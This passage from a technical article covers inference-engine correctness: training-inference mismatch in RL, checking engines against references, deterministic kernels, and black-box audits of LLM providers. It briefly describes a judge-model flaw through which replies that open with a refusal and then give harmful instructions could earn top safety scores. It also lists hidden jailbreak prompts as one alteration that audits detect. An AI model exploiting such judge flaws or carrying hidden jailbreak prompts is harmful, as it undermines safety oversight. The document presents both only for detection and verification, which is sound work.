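| On their own machine | Engine and version, exact model file and precision, hardware, sampling settings, template and optimizations |
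| Through a provider | Provider, exact model name, date, all request settings and any version identifier the service returns |
| Through a router that chooses among providers | Router and version, routing rules, the provider and model behind each answer, and any retries |

When the evaluator can't hold the provider or the version constant, Pape and colleagues advise treating the result as valid only for the date of the test.

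In an opinion piece, *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026), Ferrara applies the same idea to regulation. He writes that regimes such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 rely increasingly on model evaluations, and he argues that evaluators should be required to name the configuration that users will get. He doesn't discuss what either law already requires developers to record, so his piece doesn't show that either law has a gap.

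A label such as "2-bit" isn't enough to identify a configuration. The 2-bit version of Qwen that Ferrara tested used 2.79 bits per weight on average, because the file keeps some layers at higher precision. In his opinion piece, Ferrara says labels understate compression by a factor of 3 to 14, but the measurements in his paper show that they overstate it by 11 to 40%.

An operator who changes the setup after an evaluation can run the same prompts on both versions and compare the answers one by one. Kadadekar recommends including ordinary questions, to see whether safety answers change more than others. Comparing only the overall refusal rates could miss the problem, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The operator should also include open-ended questions, since Ferrara's compressed models passed all the other tests.

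### How a mismatch biases training

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, something scores them, and a training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. As *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, developers usually generate the answers with an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang and compute the adjustments with a separate program such as FSDP or Megatron. Both programs use the same weights, but they can give the same token different probabilities. When they do, the training program adjusts the weights using answers that were sampled from different probabilities than the ones it computes.

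Suppose a model answers with a single token, and there are three possible answers:

| Answer | Reward | Probability in the training program | Probability in the inference engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 42% | 38% |
| B | 0.5 | 20% | 20% |
| C | 0 | 38% | 42% |

A simple update raises an answer's logit if its reward is above average and lowers it if the reward is below average. Under the training program's probabilities, the average reward is 0.42 + 0.10 = 0.52, so the update should slightly lower B's logit. But the engine's samples have an average reward of 0.38 + 0.10 = 0.48, so the update raises it. The update to B goes the wrong way even though the engine and the training program assign B exactly the same probability.

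The standard correction weights each sampled token by its importance ratio, which is the token's probability in the training program divided by its probability in the engine that sampled it. In the example, each A counts 0.42/0.38 ≈ 1.11 times and each C counts 0.38/0.42 ≈ 0.90 times. The weighted samples contain the three answers in the right proportions, and B's logit falls as it should.

In practice, the weights also change during training, because the program often makes several updates with the same batch of answers. Let θ_old be the weights that generated the answers, θ the current weights, y_t the sampled token and h_t the text before it. The full ratio has two parts:

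$$\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t\mid h_t;\theta)}{\pi_{\text{infer}}(y_t\mid h_t;\theta_{\text{old}})}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t\mid h_t;\theta)}{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t\mid h_t;\theta_{\text{old}})}}_{\text{update ratio}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t\mid h_t;\theta_{\text{old}})}{\pi_{\text{infer}}(y_t\mid h_t;\theta_{\text{old}})}}_{\text{mismatch ratio}}$$

The update ratio measures how far the weights have moved, and common training methods already limit it. The mismatch ratio measures how much the two programs disagree, and would always be 1 if they agreed.

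The mismatch ratio corrects for the choice of the next token given the text so far, but not for how likely the engine was to generate that text. Multiplying the ratios of all the tokens would correct for both, but the product can become extreme. If every ratio in a 1,000-token answer were 1.01, the answer would get a weight of about 21,000.

### Training collapse and its remedies

A mismatch can slow training or make it collapse, meaning that the model's performance falls sharply instead of improving. Because many things can cause a collapse, *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduced VeXact, an engine whose token probabilities match those of FSDP exactly. By comparing runs with and without the mismatch, the researchers found that the mismatch alone is a significant factor in triggering collapse. This comparison is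 stronger evidence than one between two ordinary engines, which may differ in other ways. Training could collapse whether the training program recalculated the old probabilities itself or used the ones the engine had reported.

One group of remedies corrects the updates. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Yao and colleagues (2025) with truncated importance sampling, which caps the ratio of the training program's probability for a token to the engine's. If the training program gives a token a probability of 30% and the engine gave it 0.3%, the ratio is 100, and that one token could dominate the update. A cap of 2 limits the token's weight to 2. The cap makes training steadier but leaves part of the bias. A variant instead ignores unreliable tokens or whole answers.

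Other remedies make the two programs agree more closely. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes several, including kernels that give identical results in both. Qi and colleagues (2025) argue that BF16 rounding is a root cause of the divergence and that using FP16 in both programs greatly reduces it. In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different expert. Rollout Routing Replay records which experts the engine used and makes the training program use the same ones.

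The best remedy for a mismatch between training and inference depends on its cause. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch* describes experiments with score centering, a correction that Marek and Ryabinin proposed in 2026. When the mismatch came from rounding, because the engine ran a quantized copy of the model, score centering worked best on its own. When the engine received new weights only every 64 steps, score centering alone fell behind, but training worked when the researchers combined it with importance sampling.

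### How a bug could end up in the weights

These experiments deal with rounding, quantized copies and outdated weights, not bugs. We can fairly safely infer that a bug could also harm training, because wrong samples affect the update in the same way whatever made them wrong.

The importance ratio can correct a difference only if the engine reports the probabilities it sampled from, after any filtering. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and a top-p of 0.9 removes the third. The engine then picks the first token 74% of the time. If it reports 67%, and the training program also calculates 67%, the ratio is 1 and the program makes no correction.

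A faulty token selector like Claude's would cause a worse problem. If it always dropped a closing bracket that should have had a probability of 98%, none of the sampled answers used for training would have the bracket in that place. A ratio couldn't correct this, because it only reweights tokens that were sampled.

Some bugs leave the ratio at 1 because both programs receive the same wrong input. If a template fault removes the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the engine generates answers from the malformed prompt and the training program computes its updates from it too. The model learns to do well without the marker. Fixing the template may then make the model perform worse, because it wasn't trained on the corrected format. Running it on another engine won't help, since the effect of the bug is now in the weights.

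Routing replay could also preserve an engine fault. If the engine sends tokens to the wrong experts, the training program will copy those choices and adjust the same experts, so both programs will perform the same wrong calculation.

Developers often use a second language model to judge the answers, and its scores can also be wrong because it too runs on an inference engine. If its tokenizer cut off long texts, as happened with the NVFP4 version of Qwen3.8-27B, the judge would receive only the beginning of each long answer. A model that opened with a refusal and then gave harmful instructions could get the top safety score, and training on those scores would make such answers more common.

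## Checking an engine against a trusted reference

If a fault in the engine affects a model's weights during training, fixing the engine later doesn't undo the effect. Developers can avoid this by comparing the engine with a reference implementation, a trusted way of running the same weights, before using the engine for training or serving.

### Comparing logits

The simplest check is to run the same token IDs through both engines and compare their logits at every position. Comparing generated replies is less informative, because two correct engines can produce different text when the top tokens have nearly equal logits.

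Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it is safer to compare log-probabilities:

$$\log p_i = \ell_i - \log\sum_j e^{\ell_j}$$

Logits of (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1) both give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. If an engine returns one set and the reference returns the other, the difference is not a bug.

The positions at which the engines disagree help to locate a fault:

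| Where the difference appears | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| Everywhere, including the first token | Weights, scales, or a kernel that every token passes through |
| Not at the first token, but increasingly at later ones | Position encoding |
| Only after a reused beginning of a prompt | KV cache |
| Only beyond a certain length | Chunked prefill, or a component that selects earlier tokens |
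| Only in tokens that the engine generated itself | Decode kernels |

When both engines are given a finished text, they process it as a prompt, which tests only their prefill code. To test decode as well, the tester can have the suspect engine generate the text, save the log-probabilities it reports, and then run the finished text through the reference in one pass. Karvonen and colleagues note that prefill often processes tokens three to five times as fast as decode, so the reference pass takes less time than generating the text did.

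A comparison that starts from token numbers skips the chat template and the tokenizer, so the setup that shortened Kimi K2's prompts would have passed it. The tester should also give both engines the same messages and compare the token numbers they produce. The numbers must match exactly, because producing them involves no rounding.

When the logits differ at some position, the tester can compare layer outputs at that position to find where the engines start to differ. In a model with 64 layers, a binary search takes about six comparisons. The tester can then search within the layer in the same way to narrow the difference to a single component. EKKA, a diagnostic tool built by Gu and colleagues, automates this process. However, recording intermediate results can hide a fault. The bug in Claude's token selector, for example, appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were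 on.

### Setting a tolerance

Two correct programs seldom produce exactly the same numbers. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) generated text with Llama 3.1 8B in an ordinary engine and recomputed the log-probabilities in an ordinary training program. Between 1.0% and 47.7% of the values matched exactly, depending on the training step. A tester therefore needs a tolerance, and can set one by measuring how much the results of several known-good setups differ.

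Karvonen and colleagues did this with Qwen3-30B-A3B, using one H200 GPU and vLLM as the reference and the same random seed everywhere. They also ran setups with deliberate changes:

| Setup | Tokens that match the reference |
|---|---|
| Same setup again | about 99.9% |
| Four H200s | 98% |
| Four A100s | 98% |
| One A100 | 97% |
| FP8 KV cache | 96% |
| Hugging Face Transformers | 95% |
| 4-bit weights | 93% |

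Transformers is often the reference implementation, but in this test its output differed from vLLM's more than the output with an FP8 cache did. If the tester accepts Transformers as correct, the tolerance becomes so wide that an undeclared FP8 cache can pass. Karvonen and colleagues excluded Transformers from their main analysis for this reason, and they leave the choice of acceptable setups to the user. The figures don't show whether vLLM or Transformers was closer to the intended calculation. With Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, every accepted setup matched the reference on about 99% of tokens, so the choice of setup hardly mattered.

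A tester with only one kind of GPU can instead measure the effect of a small deliberate change, such as switching on the FP8 cache, and treat any larger difference as suspicious. This is easier to arrange, but it misses any fault with a smaller effect.

Karvonen and colleagues aim for a limit that at most 1% of correct batches exceed, and they evaluate it on data they didn't use to set it. At a 1% rate, an hourly check would raise a false alarm about every four days. The limit shouldn't be the largest difference ever seen, because a single near tie could make it too high to catch bugs.

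### Removing the noise

Developers can also try to make correct runs give identical results, so that the comparison doesn't have to allow for small differences. Thinking Machines did this with batch-invariant kernels, which reduced the 80 different answers about Richard Feynman to one.

Batch size can change the result of a sum because of rounding. Suppose a kernel must add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4 and can keep only three significant digits. If one core does the whole sum, as in a large batch, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000 after each addition and ends with 1,000. If two cores share the sum, as in a small batch, one adds 1,000 and 4 and gets 1,000, the other adds 4 and 4 and gets 8, and their total of 1,008 rounds to 1,010. The exact answer is 1,012, and neither result comes from a bug.

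Batch-invariant kernels avoid this by always grouping a request's additions in the same way. Three operations in an ordinary model need this treatment:

- In normalization, which rescales each token's numbers, one core handles all the numbers for a token, even if other cores stand idle.
- In matrix multiplication, the engine uses one kernel configuration for every batch size. In Thinking Machines' tests this was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library.
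- In attention, the kernel fixes the size of each group of earlier tokens instead of the number of groups. A standard kernel might divide 1,000 tokens into four groups of 250 in one batch and into some other number of groups in the next. The batch-invariant one always makes three groups of 256 and one of 232.

The scheduler has to keep these groups intact too. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the example of two 6,000-token prompts and a limit of 8,192 tokens per prefill step. SGLang would normally process all of one prompt and 2,192 tokens of the other, which splits a 2,048-token group. In deterministic mode, it stops at 2,048 tokens of the second prompt and leaves the rest for the next step. Over 50 trials with mixed batches, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, while the deterministic mode always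 produced one.

Sampling can also be reproducible. SGLang computes the random noise for each token from a seed the caller supplies, so the same logits, temperature and seed give the same token.

### The cost of identical results

Thinking Machines' first version took 55 seconds for a job that vLLM normally finished in 26, and a better attention kernel brought this down to 42. Later measurements vary a great deal with the size of the model and the load:

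| Measurement | Setup | Time compared with the ordinary mode |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, September 2025 | vLLM, Qwen3-8B, one GPU | 1.62 times |
| LMSYS, September 2025 | SGLang, Qwen3-8B, one H200 | 1.34 times on average with the two faster attention kernels |
| Xin and colleagues, 2026 | SGLang, Llama 3.1 8B, one H100 | 1.39 to 1.49 times |
| Xin and colleagues, 2026 | SGLang, 30B and 70B models, four H100s | 1.59 to 6.34 times |
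| Xin and colleagues, 2026 | vLLM, the same models and GPUs | 2.83 to 10.3 times |
| Xin and colleagues, 2026 | Detent, the same models and GPUs | 1.01 to 1.22 times |

Some of the largest figures come from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. When Xin and colleagues gave each system a load it could sustain, the built-in modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent in two of the slower cases.

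Detent keeps the fast kernels, since many of them are already batch-invariant. Much of the variation arises when the engine chooses a different kernel or setting based on the batch, so Detent fixes the few values that determine this choice. Its speed depends on tuning for the expected traffic. In one test, a run with settings tuned for another workload took 4.17 times as long.

Another way to get repeatable results is to keep the batch's shape constant. *CoRun* (2026) fills the empty places in each batch with padding so that the kernels always process the same number of rows. This works with any kernel whose result for a request doesn't depend on the request's place in the batch or on the other requests in it. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch's shape. It reports that this adds 5.4% to 6.9% to ordinary vLLM's latency on two Qwen3 models, while vLLM's own batch-invariant mode more than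 doubles it.

A service can't easily offer the built-in mode to only some of its customers. *LLM-42* describes a test in which one request in a batch of 11 needed deterministic output. The whole batch had to go through the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%. Developers therefore mostly use the mode for debugging and verification, as LMSYS recommends.

vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta. An operator turns it on with the environment variable `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1`. In an earlier version of this documentation, vLLM required NVIDIA's H- or B-series GPUs, but support now extends to older NVIDIA chips and some AMD and Intel ones. The developers have tested it on dozens of models, including DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b. It doesn't yet cover models split across GPUs if the data they exchange isn't a multiple of 16 bytes, though none of the tested models has this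 problem.

SGLang's flag for deterministic inference is `--enable-deterministic-inference`. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists three attention backends that support this mode, one of which can't reuse cached prompts when the mode is on. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's seeded outputs changed whenever another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p.

### Exact tests and repeatable errors

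If an engine's correct runs should be identical, even a tiny difference between two runs is evidence of a defect. A developer can run a prompt with and without the prefix cache, alone and alongside other requests, or at different positions in the batch. Xin and colleagues use 26 such tests and compare the exact bits of the first 16 log-probabilities, because these values can change without changing the chosen token. Ordinary SGLang failed nine of the tests with Llama 3.1 70B and five with Qwen3-30B-A3B, while its deterministic mode passed all of them.

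Another useful test is to check that two modes of an engine produce the same output. One of vLLM's tests generates a greedy reply with speculative decoding, where the main model checks four tokens at a time, and again without it, one token at a time, and requires the two replies to match. monishver11's *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* describes how this test sometimes failed on NVIDIA's L4 GPUs, even with batch invariance on, but passed on other hardware. The developers suspected a scheduling bug as well as a failure of batch invariance, and the account's title gives the failure of batch invariance as the cause. A test that allowed for rounding differences might have passed every time and hidden the problem.

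This would barely show in an average score. When Xin and colleagues changed only the load on ordinary SGLang, Qwen3-30B-A3B produced different text on 790 of 1,319 school mathematics problems and a different final answer on 33, but its accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%.

A deterministic engine can still be consistently wrong. With the wrong rotation layout, DeepSeek's indexer would select the same wrong tokens on every run and pass every reproducibility test, because these tests compare the engine only with itself. Xin and colleagues therefore checked accuracy separately. On the same mathematics problems, Detent scored between 0.15 points below and 0.53 points above SGLang's deterministic mode, and no difference was statistically significant.

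Deterministic modes also replace fast kernels and switch off some optimizations, so a bug in one of these disappears when the tester turns the mode on. That helps locate the bug if the tester could already reproduce the complaint, but a clean result in deterministic mode doesn't show that the setup customers use is free of bugs. A provider whose GPUs differ from the reference's in type or number also can't normally expect to match its output bit for bit.

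### How Token-DiFR scores a token

Karvonen and colleagues designed Token-DiFR (token divergence from reference) for engines that can't match the reference exactly. It needs only the tokens the provider returned, the sampling settings and the seed.

The checker runs the prompt and the reply through the reference in one pass, which gives the reference's logits at every position. It then uses the seed to recreate the random numbers that the provider's sampler should have used. These come from the Gumbel distribution, which ensures that the sampler chooses every token with exactly the probability that the model and the temperature prescribe. With logit ℓ, noise g and temperature T, the sampler takes the token with the largest sum

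$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

Let t* be the token that the provider returned, and t̂ the token with the largest sum on the reference. The score is

$$\delta = z_{\hat t} - z_{t^*}$$

If the two tokens are the same, the score is zero. Otherwise it measures how far the logits would have to shift to explain the provider's choice.

Take a temperature of 1 and three tokens:

| Token | Logit | Noise | Sum | Score if the provider returned it |
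|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.0 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| Second | 4.6 | 0.7 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Third | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 4.0 |

The reference selects the second token. If the provider returned the first, a shift of just 0.2 between the two logits would explain it, and that may be rounding. If the provider returned the third, its logits would have to be off by 4.0, which points to a wrong calculation or a faulty sampler. The seed makes the test much stricter, because without it the first token would be the most ordinary choice and even the third would be acceptable as a rare one.

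A token that top-k or top-p should have excluded gets an infinite score, so the checker clips all scores to a maximum before averaging them. Clipping also limits the effect of large finite scores. If ten tokens in a 1,000-token reply score 0.2 and the rest score zero, the average is 0.002. One more mismatch with a score of 4.0 would triple the average to 0.006, but with a maximum of 1.0 it would rise only to 0.003.

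The best maximum for the scores depends on the fault. Quantization causes many small mismatches, so Karvonen and colleagues clip at the 99.9th percentile of the scores from correct setups. For rare bugs, where a few large scores are the evidence, they clip at the 99.999th percentile. A good choice can reduce the tokens needed more than fivefold.

Finally, the checker compares the provider's average with the averages of same-sized batches from the accepted setups, and flags the provider if its average is above the limit.

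### What Token-DiFR detects

Karvonen and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty batch scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Qwen3-30B-A3B was the hardest of their three models:

| Fault | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
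| 4-bit weights | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| FP8 KV cache | 0.922 | 0.979 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.702 | 0.769 |

The results are weaker if the checker may flag at most 1% of correct batches. Within this limit, the AUC was 0.977 for 4-bit weights after 300 tokens and 0.930 for the FP8 cache after 3,000. Both reached 1.000 with more text, and checking 10,000 tokens costs a few cents at usual prices. The wrong temperature remained undetectable within the limit.

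When the checker used the provider's exact setup, Token-DiFR found the temperature error within a few thousand tokens, so mixing GPU types caused this last failure. In a correct run on a single A100, one token in a thousand scored above 4.02, compared with 3.07 for the 4-bit weights. On four A100s that threshold was only 0.75, so the type of chip can't fully explain the high scores. Karvonen and colleagues don't know whether the mixture-of-experts design or the engines' code is responsible. A fault in a setup that everyone assumes is good would also widen the tolerance.

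For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, mixing the setups made almost no difference. When the temperature was wrong, Llama's average score barely changed, but unexpectedly, 0.85% of its tokens were ones the filters should have excluded, compared with 0.04% in a correct run. At the higher temperature, the provider's top-p filter probably kept some tokens that the reference had removed.

The researchers also simulated a sampling bug somewhat like Claude's. For 1% of tokens, the sampler ignored the logits and picked at random from the top 2 or top 32 tokens. Token-DiFR detected both versions on Llama with fairly little text. On Qwen3-30B-A3B with mixed GPUs, the plain average missed the top-2 version because many harmless differences hid the few bad tokens. Setting all scores below the 99.99th percentile to zero made detection perfect with 10,000 tokens.

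If the provider doesn't allow a seed, the checker can use cross-entropy instead, which is the average of −log p over the returned tokens. It needs roughly five to ten times as much text as Token-DiFR to detect some faults, including quantization. But it detected the small temperature error better than the plain Token-DiFR average did, so running both makes sense. A dishonest provider can fool cross-entropy by running a 4-bit model at a slightly lower temperature, chosen to make the average look right. When this was tested, cross-entropy did barely better than chance, while Token-DiFR still worked.

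### Five Llama providers

Sampling at temperature zero uses no random noise, so anyone with the weights can check a public service without a seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five providers of Llama 3.1 8B and collected about 500,000 tokens from each. They compared each provider's average score with the average scores of their own copies of the model, run at different precisions.

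Groq's score fell between those of the 16-bit copy and the copy with an FP8 cache, which fits the nearly 16-bit service it advertised. SiliconFlow's score was close to the FP8 copy's, also as advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra scored higher. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the gap.

A high score therefore shows that a provider runs something different from the reference, but not that its service is worse. The checker can separate the causes by repeating the test with the provider's template. If the score falls to the normal range, the arithmetic is probably fine. The test also can't give certainty about replies at other temperatures, because a provider could deliberately use its good setup only at temperature zero, or its random sampling code could have a bug.

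Token-DiFR misses other faults as well. It checks only the generated tokens, so an engine still gets a perfect score if its tool-call parser discards a valid call. An average over many replies also hides rare failures. At GLM-5's rate of 3 to 5 bad replies in 10,000, the damaged text would make up about 0.04% of the tokens, so an operator would have to score each reply separately to find it. Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested Token-DiFR with speculative decoding, where the provider would need to record how it accepted or replaced each token.

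### Fingerprints of the internal results

A faulty calculation often produces the same token as a correct one, so comparing tokens can miss errors. *Activation-DiFR*, from the same researchers, compares activations, the numbers that pass between layers, so every token it checks provides evidence.

A model may have 4,096 or more activations per token, too many to send with each reply. The provider and the checker therefore use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P, which reduces the list a to a short one of perhaps 8 or 32 numbers. The provider sends its short list, the checker computes its own from the reference's activations â, and the score is the distance between them:

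$$d = \lVert Pa - P\hat a \rVert_2$$

This works because random projections of this kind roughly preserve relative distances, so lists that were far apart normally stay far apart. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999. Detecting the FP8 cache took 16 to 20 tokens when the GPU types differed. The sampling seed doesn't have to match.

*TOPLOC* (2025) selects the largest activations in the final hidden layer, 128 of them in the version Karvonen and colleagues describe. It encodes their positions and values as a polynomial, which takes less space than a full list. The checker recomputes the largest activations and reads the provider's values for the same positions from the polynomial. It then compares the exponent (the power of two) and mantissa (the digits) of each pair of values. Values as close as 3.99 and 4.01 can have different exponents,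 so TOPLOC allows a limited number of exponent mismatches.

TOPLOC's published thresholds are the same for every model, and Karvonen and colleagues report that they fail to detect small changes such as quantization. TOPLOC did much better with thresholds fitted to each model, but still needed more data than Activation-DiFR. To detect the FP8 cache on an A100 with an AUC of 0.999, TOPLOC needed 32 bytes per token and Activation-DiFR needed 7.25. Karvonen and colleagues developed Activation-DiFR themselves, but they tested both methods on the same outputs with the same kind of classifier.

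Neither kind of fingerprint can check the sampler. In the tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, Activation-DiFR detected a wrong temperature no better than guessing would, with false positives limited to 1% of correct batches. It would also have missed Claude's faulty token selector, because the activations are correct for whatever text the selector produced. TOPLOC also can't detect an error in the final multiplication that turns the last activations into logits. Combining fingerprints with Token-DiFR checks both the model's arithmetic and the choice of tokens.

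All comparisons with a reference require the model's weights. Anthropic or OpenAI could run these comparisons on their own services, but their customers would have to rely on tests that need only text.

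## Testing a service when only its text can be seen

Many customers of a closed model would start by running a benchmark occasionally and watching for a lower score. This can reveal a fault that damages every reply, but a rare fault barely changes the average score.

### How many questions a benchmark needs

Suppose a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly, and a fault reduces this to 40% on a share f of requests. The average score then falls by Δ = 0.4f. A tester compares a group of answers from before the fault with an equally large group from after it began. The number of questions each group needs is about

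$$n = \frac{2p(1-p)\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where p is the normal accuracy, 0.8. The z values come from the normal distribution: 1.96 keeps false alarms at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall.

Anthropic's routing error at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, so Δ is 0.0032 and each group would need about 245,000 questions. In the worst hour, the error affected 16% of requests, so Δ is 0.064 and about 610 questions per group would be enough. With 500 questions per group, the tester could reliably detect only a fall of about 7 points or more, which would require the fault to affect at least about 18% of requests.

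The formula assumes that each question is a separate request, that the fault affects requests independently, and that both groups are equally hard and have equally variable scores. Scores vary more at the lower accuracy, which raises the number needed from 610 to about 680. Sticky routing like Anthropic's breaks the independence assumption, since a tester whose requests all go to a healthy server will never see the fault. Using the same questions in both groups reduces the number needed somewhat, because differences in difficulty then cancel out.

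A right-or-wrong score also discards most of the information in a reply. If a fault affected only 0.8% of replies but each of those contained an obvious sign, such as a Thai word in an English answer, about 200 requests would give an 80% chance of seeing one. Many faults leave no such sign, so researchers have developed tests that compare the whole distribution of replies.

### Comparing two samples of replies

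Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a sample of the service's replies with a sample from a reference. The reference can be the model's published weights or, for a closed model, the same service at an earlier date. The tester samples at an ordinary temperature, because greedy decoding would check only the most likely token at each step.

The test needs a measure of similarity between two replies to the same prompt, called a kernel. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both replies have the same token. They then calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the reference P and the service Q:

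$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y'_P)] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q,y'_Q)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y_Q)]$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each source, and the last is twice the average similarity between them. If both sources have the same distribution, the terms cancel.

Suppose the reference replies "The cat sat" or "The cat ran", and the service replies "A dog sat" or "A dog ran", each with equal probability. Two replies from the same source match in 2.5 word positions on average, while replies from different sources match in 0.5. The discrepancy is 2.5 + 2.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 4.

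With limited samples, chance produces some discrepancy even between identical services. To allow for this, the tester pools all the replies, randomly splits them into two new groups and recalculates the discrepancy, repeating the process many times. The p-value is the share of these splits that give a discrepancy at least as large as the real one. If 12 of 1,000 do, p is 0.012, and the difference is significant at the 5% level.

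This kernel compares each position separately, so it can miss a change in how words combine. A service that replies "The cat sat" or "A dog ran" would look the same as one that replies "The cat ran" or "A dog sat". Kernels that compare whole replies or all their substrings avoid this problem, but they detected fewer differences with small samples.

In simulations with five models, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. It used 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each. The alterations included 4-bit quantization, 8-bit quantization and watermarking, which biases word choice so that software can later recognise the text. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights, but customers would seldom want an alert about that difference.

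In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (one model at one provider) for four Llama models. They accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as correct, and flagged an endpoint only if its output differed from both. The test flagged 11, including every Perplexity endpoint. Perplexity's replies to the same prompt varied less than the reference's, which could come from a lower temperature, a stricter filter or different weights. Co-author Percy Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say that Together saw nothing of the research before publication.

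### Ranking one reply among many

A tester who has the model's weights needs only one reply per prompt from the service. In the method from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), the tester first generates 100 replies to each prompt on a local copy of the model, then scores these and the service's reply by how unlikely their tokens are. For each token, the local copy ranks the vocabulary from most to least likely. A reply's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so a reply containing only top-ranked tokens scores zero.

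If the service runs the same model with the same settings, its reply is simply one more draw from the distribution that produced the other 100. Its score is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere in the sorted list. With m local replies, its position as a fraction is

$$r = \frac{1}{m}\left(\#\text{lower} + U\cdot\#\text{equal}\right)$$

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. Over many prompts, r should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A faulty service that chooses unlikely tokens too often will produce too many values near 1.

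The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far n sorted ranks depart from an even spread, in which the i-th rank would be eᵢ = (i − ½)/n. It adds up the squared gaps and a small constant:

$$\omega^2 = \sum_i (r_{(i)} - e_i)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

With four prompts, ranks of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and give a test statistic of about 0.02. Ranks of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give about 0.38. The real test uses 100 prompts.

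Zhu and colleagues also tested services that send only some requests to an altered model. They averaged a test's statistical power over every share of requests sent to the altered model, from 0 to 100%. A test at the 5% level that cannot tell the models apart would score about 0.05 on this measure.

| Alteration | Rank test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights, three models | 0.39 to 0.64 | 0.21 to 0.63 |
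| 8-bit weights, three models | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Hidden jailbreak prompt, two models | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

Both tests detected most of the hidden prompts and almost none of the 8-bit models. A template fault that substantially changes the prompt should therefore be easier to detect than a small arithmetic error. The rank test can use ordinary user questions, so a dishonest provider would find it hard to recognise the test queries and send them to a better model. Zhu and colleagues haven't tested it against a provider who knows the method and tries to evade it.

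### Rebuilding probabilities from repeated requests

*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method for models whose developer's service returns token probabilities. The tester sends each of 12 prompts 50 times and limits each reply to one token. Each prompt asks the model to choose at random among a few digits, so the tester can estimate each digit's probability from how often the tested service returns it.

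Suppose the reference gives the digit 1 a probability of 80% and the digit 2 a probability of 20%, and the service returns 30 ones and 20 twos. The test compares the observed shares θ with the reference probabilities π using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_i \theta_i \log\frac{\theta_i}{\pi_i}$$

In this example, D is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.2), or about 0.10. A correct service would average about 0.01 rather than zero, because 50 choices seldom match the probabilities exactly. Wu and colleagues estimate this excess by simulation and subtract it.

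The test covered seven services that offered the July 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, with DeepSeek's own service as the reference. A second sample from DeepSeek scored −0.0007, which is consistent with no difference. All six third-party services differed significantly from the reference, with scores from 0.12 at DeepInfra to 0.57 at Aliyun.

Every outside service failed, which is a reason for caution. Only the reference itself passed, so it isn't clear how a correct deployment on other hardware would score. The saved records also omit top-p, so different defaults may explain some of the results. The test also treats the reference's probabilities as exact, although they come from one request per prompt.

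A second part of *Ventor-QTest* looks for occasional large deviations. The service writes 20 texts of 500 tokens, and the reference calculates how improbable each token was. The test subtracts the average that the reference's own choices would give at that position:

$$e_t = -\log p(y_t) - H(p)$$

H is the entropy, the average of −log p over the possible next tokens. If the service matches the reference, the e values average close to zero over a long text. StreamLake had the smallest median deviation of the seven services, but its worst text deviated by 0.050, compared with 0.035 for DeepSeek's worst and 0.060 for DigitalOcean's. Twenty texts are too few to estimate how often such deviations occur. This part also shares a weakness with the cross-entropy check, because a lower temperature can cancel out the effect of a worse model.

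### Watching a service every hour

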